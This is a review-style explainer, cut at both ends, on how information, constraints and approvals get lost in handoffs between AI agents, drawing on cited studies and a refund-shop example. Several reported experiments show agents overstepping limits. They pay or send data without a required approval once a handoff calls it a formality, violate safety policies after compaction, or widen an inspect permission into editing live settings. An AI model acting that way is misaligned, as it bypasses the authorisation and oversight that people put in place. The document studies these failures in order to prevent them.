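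The researchers injected the message faults themselves, so these figures can't show how many failures in real systems come from messages. They do show that using a different model does little to make up for information that never arrives, and in most of these workflows the agents had no later chance to get it. The model mattered more when the information was still available. In the flat topology, between 36.8% and 61.6% of tasks that normally succeeded failed under a fault, depending on the model. In the other two topologies, about 97% failed with every model.

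A stronger model might have noticed more of the incomplete messages, but this experiment didn't include one. AgentChaos used stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On a set of programming problems, a system that passes work down a pipeline lost 46 to 49 percentage points with each of four models, while three other systems lost 15 to 24. In the project page's figures for these problems, the pipeline did worst with every model but the order of the other three systems changed, although the page claims that the ranking was identical for all four models.

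A better model can make a multi-agent system perform worse if it follows a bad instruction. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested three multi-agent systems on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. One of them, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that checks each answer. The researchers told the judge to trust the answers without checking, then introduced errors into the reasoning behind them. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.61% of the tasks it could normally solve, because the judge often ignored the instruction and questioned the answers anyway. With GPT-5, which followed the instruction much more closely, it solved only 6.32%.

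### Resending the message or checking the source

Zhou and colleagues then tried to protect the agents and found that lost messages and incomplete messages needed different remedies. The software handled lost and repeated messages by resending requests that got no response and suppressing duplicates. It handled incomplete or altered messages by checking whether the evidence contained what the task required and, if not, fetching the information again from the source. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, resending and duplicate suppression rescued 67.9% and evidence checks rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

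When part of the content was missing, the evidence checks raised the success rate from 55.6% to 100%. On a set of forum tasks, they raised it from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault. In one test of the flat topology, every unprotected run succeeded, but an agent accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of them. The second route hid the fault, so a developer who looked only at the results would have found nothing to repair.

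A failed check has to lead back to the source, because asking the sender to repeat a message doesn't help if the sender holds the wrong version. Saltzer and colleagues applied a similar idea when they made the copying program read the file from the disk again. Going back to the source only when a check fails, rather than every time, saved two web requests in each run without a fault, a reduction of 15.4% with the sequential topology and 13.3% with the flat one.

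This protection fails when the fault also reaches the new evidence. In a test with 18 runs per condition, the sequential topology without protection failed every time. With protection, it succeeded in all 18 runs when the corruption affected only the original handoff, and in none when it also affected the message that brought the new evidence. The flat topology succeeded in all 18 under both conditions because of its direct route, but when the corruption reached that route too, protection saved none of the runs. In the shop, a policy agent that doubts the summary can reread the customer's email, but if the shop's mail software cut off the email when it arrived, the same sentence will still be missing.

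The checks also depend on a list of what the evidence must contain, which the researchers could write because they knew what each task needed. The shop could require an order number and an amount for every refund, but the shortened summary would still pass unless someone had also thought to require information about the card.

### Repeated messages, and how often faults occur

In apparent contrast to these findings, Jia and colleagues found communication faults to be the least harmful kind they tried, but they tested these faults on only one system and did not alter the content of messages. They sent a message several times, returned it to its sender, or sent it to the wrong agents. The system they tested, MetaGPT, imitates a software company and has fixed rules that filter out such messages before any agent reads them. The filters caught every one, and MetaGPT still solved more than 93%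 of its usual tasks. The other two systems in the study had no separate message component to test.

A closer comparison comes from Jia and colleagues, who removed essential constraints or details from an agent's output before the next agent received it. They classify this fault as a planning error by the agent. With the fault, Camel, in which two agents talk back and forth, solved about 67% of the tasks it could normally solve. MetaGPT solved more than 90% of its own, because it keeps all messages in a shared pool where later agents can find what is missing. The pool serves the same purpose as the second route in the flat topology, but it also lets an agent look up earlier messages that were not sent to it directly.

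These experiments don't show how often messages go missing in practice, because the researchers chose when to damage them. Communication issues made up only 2.6% of the bug reports that Rehman and colleagues studied, and that figure includes wrongly formatted messages and mistakes in assigning roles as well as failed transmission. One developer reported, for example, that a network proxy had stopped agents from reaching each other over A2A. Silent failures are less likely to be reported than an obvious one like this.

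*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) matches the faults it introduces to incidents found in 1,774 MCP software repositories, to make its tests more realistic. The mix of faults still reflects what people report publicly, so the paper describes it as a stress test rather than a basis for certification.

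## Message formats that leave the meaning open

The evidence checks in the previous section worked because someone had listed what each message had to contain. A program called a validator can use a schema to check every message against such a list and reject any value outside a permitted set. The validator doesn't need a language model, so the same message always gets the same result. But it compares the message only with the schema, and has no access to the order, customer or manager that the message is about.

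### The refund as a typed record

The shop's policy agent might send its ruling as prose: "Refund of 480 approved under the 30-day rule for the coffee machine. A sum this size needs a manager's approval. Please deal with it by Friday." The shop could replace this message with a record of six fields.

| Field | What the schema allows | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| Order identifier | The letter R and six digits | R204817 |
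| Amount | A number above zero | 480.00 |
| Currency | USD or EUR | USD |
| Approval status | Not needed, pending, granted or refused | Pending |
| Requested action | Pay, get approval or reject the claim | Get approval |
| Deadline | Date, time and time zone | 20 November 2026, 17:00 UTC |

The validator now rejects a ruling that omits the currency, the error that made the shop pay 480 euros. It also rejects "about 480" because it isn't a number and "Friday" because it isn't a date. It rejects "Approved under the 30-day rule" as a status, so the policy agent has to pick one of the four allowed values. A schema can also link fields, for instance by forbidding "pay" while the status is "pending".

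Suppose the policy agent has approved the claim under the 30-day rule and enters "granted" and "pay". The format permits this combination, so the validator passes the record and the payment agent sends the money, although no manager has signed. The prose version included a sentence about the manager that a careful receiver might have questioned, but the record omits it.

The schema is at fault because it doesn't specify whose approval the field records. Renaming the field "manager's approval" would help. It would be better to replace the status with the reference number of the manager's sign-off, which the payment software can look up before it pays. That check goes beyond the schema because it compares the message with the shop's own records.

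Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, looked for the same boundary in agents' tool calls. They described each tool in prose, in a schema, or in a schema with detailed error messages, and generated all three from one source so they contained the same information. They then counted calls that broke the tool's rules and calls that obeyed the rules but were wrong for the task. Schemas reduced the first kind of mistake and left the second unchanged. This was a pilot with one tiny model, which completed no task under any condition, so it is better evidence for the distinction than for the size of the effect.

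### Valid records that two agents read differently

An amount can be ambiguous even when the message names the currency. Payment software that counts in cents reads 480 USD as $4.80. A plain number field allows either reading, but the schema can prevent the error by calling the field "amount in cents" or requiring two decimals.

Ambiguous references cause similar trouble. Suppose the policy agent tells a stock agent to "set the counter" after a return. The shop counts both units in stock and units returned, and "set" could mean adding one to the counter or resetting it to zero. A record can name the counter, the operation and the value. If the message arrives twice, setting the counter to 13 again is harmless, but adding one again makes the count too high.

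Agents often treat an empty optional field as an answer. The shop might add an optional field for whether the customer has cancelled her card. If the intake agent leaves it empty, the payment agent may read that as "no", even though the intake agent may not have checked. Making the field required with only "yes" and "no" is worse, since an agent that doesn't know must guess. The field needs a third value, such as "not stated".

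A record also makes a guess look as reliable as a fact. An order number that the intake agent read from a blurry photo appears in the same form as one it copied from the database. Some formats include a confidence field, but an agent can be confidently wrong, like the one described earlier that gave its mistaken review 10 out of 10. Recording where the value came from may be more useful, because the receiver can then decide whether to look the value up.

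Meanings can also change while the format stays the same. The shop might start including shipping in "amount". Old and new records pass both the old and new validators, so two agents on different versions interpret the same amount differently without triggering an error. A version number in each message lets the receiver reject versions it doesn't support.

A message format can also leave out replies that the receiving agent needs. If it allows only "paid" and "not paid", a payment agent that finds two orders for the same machine can't ask which one the customer means. It has to pick one or answer "not paid" without explaining why.

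### Naming the act

The older agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL handled refusals and questions with the performative, a label in a separate field from the content that showed what kind of message it was. The policy agent would have had to choose between "inform", to tell the payment agent that a signature was missing, and "request", to ask it to get the signature. The payment agent could have answered "agree", "refuse" or "not-understood".

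FIPA also defined these acts formally, by what the sender believes and intends. For example, an agent that sends "inform" must believe the content, though this is hard to verify from outside.

Agents built on language models mostly write to each other in plain prose, so the purpose of a message is usually expressed in a phrase like "please deal with it". *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) notes that few studies have examined whether prose suits the job. A2A messages can carry structured data alongside text, but the builders still have to agree on what that data means.

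Some current formats bring back the separate field under another name. In a post on GitHub's blog, Gwen Davis recommends an "action schema" and gives the example of an agent that handles bug reports. Told to "analyze this issue and help the team take action", different agents might reasonably close the report, assign it, escalate it or do nothing. With the schema, the agent must return exactly one of four actions: ask for more information and list what is missing, assign the report to a named person, close it as a duplicate of a numbered report, or take no action. If it returns anything else, the software retries or escalates.

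Her first option lets the agent ask the sender for clarification. The label alone wouldn't be enough, because "request" doesn't specify what the sender wants, and a sender can choose the wrong label just as the policy agent chose the wrong approval status. Davis's schema therefore ties each action to the details it needs, such as the number of the duplicated report.

### Typed messages against free text

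Davis makes a larger claim, that most failures in multi-agent workflows "come down to missing structure, not model capability." She bases it on GitHub's experience with its Copilot assistant and internal automations, where one agent might close an issue that another had just opened. The post gives no counts, so it is useful as an engineer's diagnosis but doesn't show how often missing structure is the cause. Two experiments published in November 2026 only partially support the claim.

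*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) gave each of 25 agents a coded message that only one other agent could decode. Agents could write only to their direct neighbours, so a request had to pass from agent to agent and the answer had to return the same way. In one version, agents used three types of message to request decoding, return the decoded text, or ask a neighbour to pass something on. In the other, they wrote free-form messages. The experiment covered eleven open-weight models in four topologies, with three runs of each combination.

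Compared with typed messages, free text raised the average success rate for seven models and lowered it for four. When the agents were arranged in a line, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 96% of the time with free text and 55% with typed messages. In a ring, Gemma 4 31B succeeded 89% of the time with typed messages and 77% with free text, although a gap that small could be chance with three runs. Kostromin and colleagues think free text helped the weaker models in topologies with short routes because a single sentence could contain the whole routing instruction.

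Success depended heavily on model capability, ranging from 1% to 91% across models when agents in a line exchanged typed messages. The two gpt-oss models failed almost completely with either format. When several requests arrived at once, they handled one and dropped the rest. Checking the form of each message separately cannot catch this mistake.

Typed messages made the failures much easier to trace. Because the correct route was known, a program could label messages as misrouted, dropped or duplicated. For example, 45% of the messages GLM-5.2 sent in the line were duplicates, which explained why the model needed twice the minimum number of calls. But the content was only a coded string, with nothing to misinterpret, so the experiment can't show whether a schema helps agents agree on meaning.

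Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested messages closer to the refund ruling. An orchestrator read a request that mixed two binding rules with background sentences and a withdrawn draft. It passed the rules to two workers and to a merger agent, which combined the workers' proposals into a decision. The 48 invented tasks concerned computer access, payments and new suppliers, and the agents ran on Qwen3-8B. These are the results when nobody tampered with the messages.

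| Format of the handoff | Correct decision | Decision broke a rule | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Rules a program can check | 47.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |

JSON, a common text format for records with named fields, beat free text by three tasks out of 48. The small gain is unsurprising because each rule, though it had its own entry and identifier, was still written as a sentence, and no program checked the decision against it. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of how summaries lose the limits on the use of sensitive facts. Stating those limits explicitly reduced leaks, but a typed JSON schema did not reliably do better than free text.

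In the third format, the orchestrator quoted each rule word for word and added a condition that a program could check, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. If the decision broke a condition, the merger got one chance to correct it, and the system stopped if that failed. Broken rules fell by about three quarters, but the system decided only two more tasks correctly. Most of the gain came from refusing to act. The shop would want that for a large refund, but it would be expensive if it happened with every third customer.

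The remaining rule violations came from the orchestrator, which sometimes wrote a valid condition that misstated the rule. Likewise, "granted" in the shop's record had the right form but the wrong content. When the researchers supplied the orchestrator's conditions correctly, no committed decision broke a rule.

The extra structure didn't help every model. With gpt-oss-20b, agents broke a rule in 1 of 36 tasks when handoffs used JSON and in 4 when they used a cryptographically signed version of checkable rules. With Gemma 4 12B, they broke a rule in 3 and 6 tasks, respectively. These gaps are too small to rank the formats, but on gpt-oss-20b, checkable rules also lowered the share of correct decisions by 33 percentage points compared with JSON. A model that already follows rules written as sentences has little to gain from translating them into conditions, and it can make new mistakes in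 the translation.

### When a strict format makes the work worse

Formats can also harm the work itself. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, July 2026) reports on a line of five agents that ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. The agents solved 45.0% of a set of school maths problems when they exchanged JSON and 82.0% when they exchanged plain text, while the model working alone solved 75.0%. On short programming tasks, the figures were 56.0% with JSON, 81.7% with plain text and 96.3% alone.

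Prajapati and Mohite conclude that builders should avoid JSON between small models because, they say, the model produced malformed JSON 30 to 40% of the time. When the software couldn't read a record, it passed the raw text to the next agent anyway, and fragments of broken records accumulated from one agent to the next. Davis instead advises retrying, repairing or escalating an invalid message before it spreads. The comparison is also weak because the JSON runs covered only 200 of the 500 maths problems and 50 of the 164 programming tasks, and the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions along with the format.

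Software can now prevent malformed records. *Less Is More* (2026) notes that the major model providers offer schema-constrained output as a standard feature, and that guided decoding can enforce a schema on open-weight models. As the model writes, guided decoding blocks any text that would break the schema, so the model can't leave out a bracket or invent a status, though it can still choose the wrong status from the list. Later evidence also suggests that small size alone doesn't explain format failures. Qwen3-8B, used in Chen and colleagues' experiment, is about as small, yet none of the 48 JSON runs in the table above ended in a format failure.

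The instructions around a format may matter as much as the format. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) compared three formats on multi-step questions and programming problems: free text, labelled slots filled with prose, and JSON-style records with mostly fixed options. They then let two automatic tools rewrite each agent's instructions. These are the average scores.

| Messages | Original instructions | After the first tool | After the second tool |
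|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Labelled slots | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Structured records | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Adding structure at first lowered scores by about three points, and better instructions recovered the loss. The final differences are too small to show which format is better, since the second tool changed scores in individual set-ups by between -6 and +20 points. But a builder who switches to a schema and keeps the old instructions may see a drop that has little to do with the schema.

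Long records are also hard for models to read. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested models on the JSON that tools return. Cutting the records to the parts needed for the answer raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. Choosing what to cut required knowing the answers, so this is the most that simplification could achieve. The result still supports sending the payment agent six fields rather than the whole order history.

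Davis notes that not every step needs structure, as long as the outcome is one of a small set of explicit actions. The policy agent could work through the refund rules in prose and fill in the record only at the end. None of these experiments tested that division directly. The shop would also have to decide whether to pass the prose on, because a payment agent that receives it with the record can again take "approved under the 30-day rule" as permission to pay.

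## Context and constraints lost at handoffs

After the shop's policy agent fills in its record, the shop still has to decide what else, if anything, to give the payment agent. It could send every message in the case, a summary, the record alone, or a link to the agents' shared notes file. Each option has drawbacks, and most of them can lose the sentence about the manager's approval.

A single agent faces the same choice when a task outgrows its context window, the amount of text its model can read at once. The agent then summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction, and it is effectively a handoff from the agent to itself.

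### Four ways to hand over work

| What the receiver gets | What it costs | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The model reads every message again, and the shop pays for it | Nothing, though the receiver may overlook a sentence |
| Summary | A model has to write it | Whatever the writer thought unimportant |
| Structured record | Someone has to design the fields | Whatever has no field |
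| Shared store | Someone has to keep the entries current | Whatever the receiver doesn't think to look up |

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these options on 739 invented tasks. In each task, a model took over half-finished work, such as an order whose delivery address another agent had already changed. It had to respect earlier decisions, use updated facts and avoid repeating finished steps. The model received the full history, only the latest part, or a structured record of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. The record and the latest part were equally long. These are the shares of tasks in which the model met every requirement.

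| Receiving model | Latest part | Structured record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Every model did best with the full history, but even GPT-5.4, given that history, missed at least one requirement in 42% of tasks. The record had a small advantage on the coding tasks because the model that wrote it knew which fields the final report needed. But on a score that gives partial credit for meeting requirements, Kimi K2 did slightly worse with the record than with the latest messages.

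In many systems, an agent keeps a running summary and adds new events to it, so each version starts from the last one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured information loss over chains of handoffs with six models and found that most of it came from summarising summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that loss.

That requires keeping the originals somewhere, and stored notes go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of memory stores that only added entries. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents did worse with these stores than with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the answers accurate.

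### Full traces or separate contexts

In June 2025, two AI companies published posts a day apart that seemed to give opposite advice. The first was *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* by Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. It asks one agent for the background and another for the bird. The first agent misunderstands and draws a background like the one in Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and the orchestrator has to combine the two.

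Yan argues that giving both agents the original request helps only a little, because earlier conversation and tool results also shaped how the orchestrator divided the work. He therefore recommends sharing full agent traces. Even that isn't enough when agents work at the same time, since neither can see the other's choices, and the bird and background may end up in different styles. His default is a single agent that works through the task in order. For very long tasks, he suggests using a separate model to compress the history, though he says this is hard to get right.

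Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) argues for separate contexts. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel, each in its own context window, and return condensed findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test.

The system also used about 15 times as many tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes) as an ordinary chat. On a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concludes that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. The 90.2% gain is therefore weak evidence that isolating contexts itself helps. A fairer comparison would let the single agent use as many tokens, although it might fill its context window first.

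The two companies disagreed less than their advice suggests. Anthropic's subagents only collect information, and the company warns that most coding tasks suit this design poorly. Yan accepted subagents that answer a well-defined question. Subagents suit work whose parts don't have to fit together. Two agents can look up the board members of different companies without conflict, but agents making a game's bird and background have to make them match. To avoid losing information in a "game of telephone" on the way back to the lead agent, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their results to files and send the lead a reference.

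Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that some multi-agent designs had begun to work at Cognition, mostly those in which one agent makes the changes and others advise it. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. The review agent works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan explains that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a reviewer without the user's instructions can question bad instructions. When an agent asks a stronger model for advice, however, he recommends sending that model a copy of the full context.

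These are a company's observations about its own product, and the post gives no figures for a reviewer that did share context. Still, they suggest that the right amount of context depends on the receiver's job. The reviewer can start without the shared context because its comments go back to Devin, which still has the user's instructions and decides which comments to follow. If the shop's payment agent starts without the rule about the manager, no later step stops the payment.

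Yan also found that agents tend to assume the agents they start know everything they know. He lists passing on context "without drowning the receiver" among the open problems.

### Summaries drop rules before facts

Summaries usually lose some kinds of information more than others. *Facts Without Rules* tested this in 36 invented workplace scenarios. Each included a conversation with facts the next agent needed and private details with a restriction on their use, such as "for the coordinator only". A language model scored how well each restriction survived the handoff, from 0 for absent to 1 for intact. The average was about 0.80 in free-text handoffs without a length limit. With a 25-word limit, the average fell to about 0.57, while the facts survived almost completely.

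Vague limits such as "use discretion" also led to more leaks, in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases with the three models, compared with under 15% for explicit limits. A list of who may see each detail brought leaks down to 0 of 48 cases with each of the two main models. But the researchers had taken that list from the answer key, and when they supplied a wrong one, 44 of 48 cases leaked. An agent that read every limit directly, with no handoff, still leaked, so a full history doesn't guarantee that the receiver obeys the rules in it.

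Agents also lose constraints during compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gave agents three rules to follow and found that about one was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In recorded sessions with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A plausible reason is that the code shows what the agent is building but not which prohibitions it has obeyed. Saving the full text to a file before each compaction did not consistently improve benchmark results, presumably because an agent has to know that something is missing before it looks for it.

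*Governance Decay* (2026) reports that none of seven models violated a safety policy when the full context included it. After a single compaction, they violated it in 30% of runs, and in up to 59% with DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. A separate model then checked 405 compacted contexts, including some from simulated attacks, and found the policy in only 90. Agents with those contexts never violated it, while the violation rate among the other 315 was 38%. One model violated the policy 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, but never did after the researchers restored it by hand.

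The remedy in that study, called constraint pinning, is to copy the rule unchanged past the compaction step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar result from a test in which compaction kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints, while extracting the constraints separately and pinning them kept most.

Delegation can also widen a permission. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the general problem constraint drift. In one of their examples, an agent with permission to inspect a system ends up editing its live settings. In another, the instruction "do not delete outside auth", where auth is a folder of code, becomes "clean up irrelevant files".

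They propose storing the rules outside the conversation. Each rule would have an identifier, a version, a scope, an expiry date and a condition that a program can check. Before any critical action, the program would compare the action with the current rules, so a rule would still apply even if a handoff had left it out. This works only if the program can tell what an action will do and the condition has the same meaning as the original sentence. In the experiments on checkable rules, models sometimes wrote valid conditions that misstated the rule.

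### When the approval becomes a formality

Pinning a rule keeps it from going missing, but a handoff can still mention the rule without treating it as binding. In one case from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), an agent had to send a vendor a summary before a deadline. Sending it outside the company required a security review, and nobody had approved sharing it. A reviewer agent noticed this, but the handoff described the approval as a formality that someone could complete later and that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

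The permissions had not changed between the review and the action. A search of the handoff for "approval" would have found the word, and a judge asked whether the handoff mentioned the problem would have said yes.

Sun and colleagues describe an unresolved condition like this, which they call a blocker, with four fields. Here they are for the shop's refund.

| Field | What it records | The refund |
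|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Which action the agent must not take yet | Don't pay |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | A manager signs |
| Owner | Who can settle it | The manager on duty |
| Fallback | What the agent may do meanwhile | Ask the manager and hold the money |

The policy agent's original note about the manager gives only the prerequisite and a hint of the owner.

The tasks involved subjects such as customer-data exports, restricted documents and audit log changes. For each task, the researchers decided in advance which action was forbidden, who could allow it and what the agent could do instead. A reviewer with access to all the facts identified the blocker. A separate model call then wrote the handoff, which contained text, a recommended action and status fields. Finally, an executor agent chose an action from a short list. It could see the handoff, the goal and any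 notes urging it to proceed, but not the policy or the approval records.

The study measured three things:

- **Preservation:** the handoff still makes the forbidden action wait until someone resolves the blocker.
- **Deactivation:** the handoff has weakened or lost the blocker, for example by presenting it as a caveat, postponing it or leaving out a field that the next agent needs.
- **Forbidden action:** the executor chose the action that the original facts ruled out.

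A program classified almost every handoff as either preserved or deactivated, partly by searching the text and partly by using the writing model's own report of what it had kept. Because such self-reports may be unreliable, five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing how they had been produced. Their majority agreed with the program on about 93% of the cases it could decide, but on only 65% on whether the handoff named an owner.

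### Why damaged handoffs don't always lead to forbidden actions

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations, and the reviewer correctly identified the blocker in every one. In all 336 control episodes, the handoff explicitly preserved the blocker, and no executor took a forbidden action. In the other 960, the handoff was rewritten in ways that might happen in an office.

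| What happened to the handoff | Deactivation | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated summaries (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for the next agent to deal with (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Blocker folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Earlier exception offered as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
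| Summaries that kept the required fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summaries damaged the handoffs most, but ownership deferral led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. Deactivation refers to damage in the handoff text, and an agent can lose a field without being pushed towards the wrong choice. The summaries lost or weakened the stop status in 86.1% of episodes and the owner in 88.9%, but the fallback in only 54.2%, which left many executors with a safe action to take.

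Ownership deferral replaces a named person's duty with an optional check by the executor. In one example, an old memory note stood in for authorisation. Such a handoff gives the executor a reason to go ahead. The instructions probably strengthened the effect, since they told the executor to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

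The gap between the two conditions also depends on how the summaries are produced. In another test, with 48 episodes per version, a light summary deactivated 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff with two summarising steps deactivated all of them, and 54.2% of executors took the forbidden action. With more steps and text that stressed agreement on delivery, about 80% did. The versions differed in number of steps, fields and wording all at once, so the test can't show which of these mattered most.

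### Repairing the record or checking the action

The researchers then ran each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executor set-ups. Starting from the same handoffs, they either restored missing fields or changed what the executor was to do with them.

| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
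| All but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but the prerequisite, the owner or the fallback | 90.6–92.2% | 0.0% |
| Executor checks for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Executor must have authorisation | 85.9% | 0.0% |

Most of the reduction in forbidden actions came from the stop status. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding it alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding the prerequisite alone cut them only to 73.4%. In the shop example, "do not pay until a manager signs" is therefore much safer than "this needs a manager's approval", though a person might read both as the same instruction.

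Restoring all four fields also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the fallback, so the executor had a safe recommendation to follow. That can't fully explain the drop in forbidden actions, which also fell to zero when the researchers left out the fallback and kept the old recommendation.

Checks at the executor worked nearly as well, but they didn't repair the handoffs. After the milder check, executors took the forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs, but 95.3% of the handoffs they read still had a deactivated blocker. A test that scores only the final action would pass this system almost every time. If the shop later stores the handoff as a memory, or gives it to an agent without the same check, the handoff will still describe the missing approval as a formality. Sun and colleagues point out this risk but didn't pass the damaged handoffs to further agents.

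A shop that can add only one of the two might still prefer the check, since it runs right before the payment and also catches mistakes that began elsewhere. The checks in this experiment were mostly instructions to a model, though one version used a permission result that the researchers supplied. Payment software that blocks payments without a valid sign-off would be stronger than either.

The numbers come from invented tasks with fixed permissions and a short list of actions. In the conditions with repeated summaries, a single model response contained all the simulated steps and the final handoff, so separate agents never passed the summary along. The executor had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative, and a more suspicious agent might have asked about the approval. The researchers also chose wording that pushed towards action, so the rates don't show how often blockers weaken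 in ordinary systems.

Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% of blockers and never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning deactivated 64.8% and took a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. The pattern recurred in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building agents, though with only eight episodes per condition. Ownership deferral led to six forbidden actions in AutoGen and five in LangGraph, while the controls led to none.

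### Deciding when to repair a handoff

Sun and colleagues knew what each handoff in their experiment should contain, but a running system has to detect missing information itself and decide whether getting it is worth an interruption. In *BRIDGE*, Su, Li and colleagues built a program to do this, which they released in October 2026.

BRIDGE starts from a contract that lists the facts each part of the work needs and which agents should supply and receive them. As the agents exchange messages and use tools, BRIDGE records where each fact came from and where it went. It looks for facts that no agent has produced, facts that went to the wrong agent, and facts that arrived but that the receiver hasn't used. It can then, for example, ask the sender for a missing fact, fetch it from a file, or rewrite the message to include evidence the receiver already has.

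Before making a repair, BRIDGE consults results from an earlier experiment. The researchers took 200 recorded runs, put faults into 150 of them and continued each from the same point with and without a repair. They counted how often the repair rescued the task (h), made no difference (n) or ruined it (x), and combined these rates with the normalised cost (c):

u = h − 0.25n − 2x − 0.25c

With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, rewriting the message rescued 12 of 25 tasks and ruined none. The cost counts as 1, so the value of rewriting is 0.48 − 0.13 − 0.25 = 0.10. Asking the sender rescued 8 of 52, which gives 0.15 − 0.21 − 0.25 = −0.31. BRIDGE makes a repair only if this value is positive, the repair ruined at most 5% of tasks, and at least five cases support the estimate. It then checks that the fact has reached its destination and, if not, sends the original message instead.

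| Benchmark | Model | Without BRIDGE | With BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILO-BENCH | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 63.3% | 75.6% |
| SILO-BENCH | GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.9% | 77.8% |
| TeamBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 48.9% | 60.0% |
| TeamBench | GPT-5.6-Terra | 46.7% | 52.2% |

On SILO-BENCH with DeepSeek, making every possible repair lowered the share of tasks that the agents completed in full to 56.7%. That was below the result with no repairs, although the difference could be chance. Of the repairs that BRIDGE rejected, 87.5% would have changed nothing. Agents often manage without a missing detail, and a question about something they already have can distract them.

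The results for GPT-5.6-Terra are harder to credit to repairs. The paper's token counts for SILO-BENCH show no rewritten messages with that model, which the paper attributes to BRIDGE rejecting rewrites as not worth the extra tokens. Something else must have produced the 8.9-point gain. The reported 2.0% increase in token use also leaves out the tokens BRIDGE used to look for gaps. With those included, total token use rose by 20.4% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 50.5% for DeepSeek.

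Su and colleagues also tested how well BRIDGE recognises a failed handoff in 562 logs from the MAST dataset. They report an F1 score of 69.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra. F1 combines precision, the share of reported failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the program reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the logs contained a handoff failure and half were controls. A program that labelled every log a failure would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. BRIDGE's score is only about three points higher. Four other methods scored between 67.9% and 69.4% with the same model, and with DeepSeek one of them narrowly beat BRIDGE. BRIDGE needed fewer tokens than those four, but its score is weak evidence that it can tell a broken handoff from a sound one.

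BRIDGE would also have trouble with the vendor's summary. The executor was told that the approval was missing and acknowledged it, so a program that tracks facts could count that fact as delivered and used. To catch the error, the contract would have to make the approval a condition for sending, and someone would have to write that condition before the handoff reduced the approval to a formality.

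## Unclear roles and task boundaries

A program such as BRIDGE can check whether the payment agent has received notice of a missing approval, but it can't make any agent responsible for getting the approval. That duty has to be part of an agent's role, which defines the work the agent should do and the decisions it may make.

### What a role description leaves out

Builders usually specify an agent's role by giving it a list of tools, a place in the order of work, and a prompt with its title and instructions. Its place in the order determines what the agent sees and who reads its output. *ExRole* (2026), which tested roles with the trained models held fixed, found that a role's usefulness depended on when the agent acted in the sequence.

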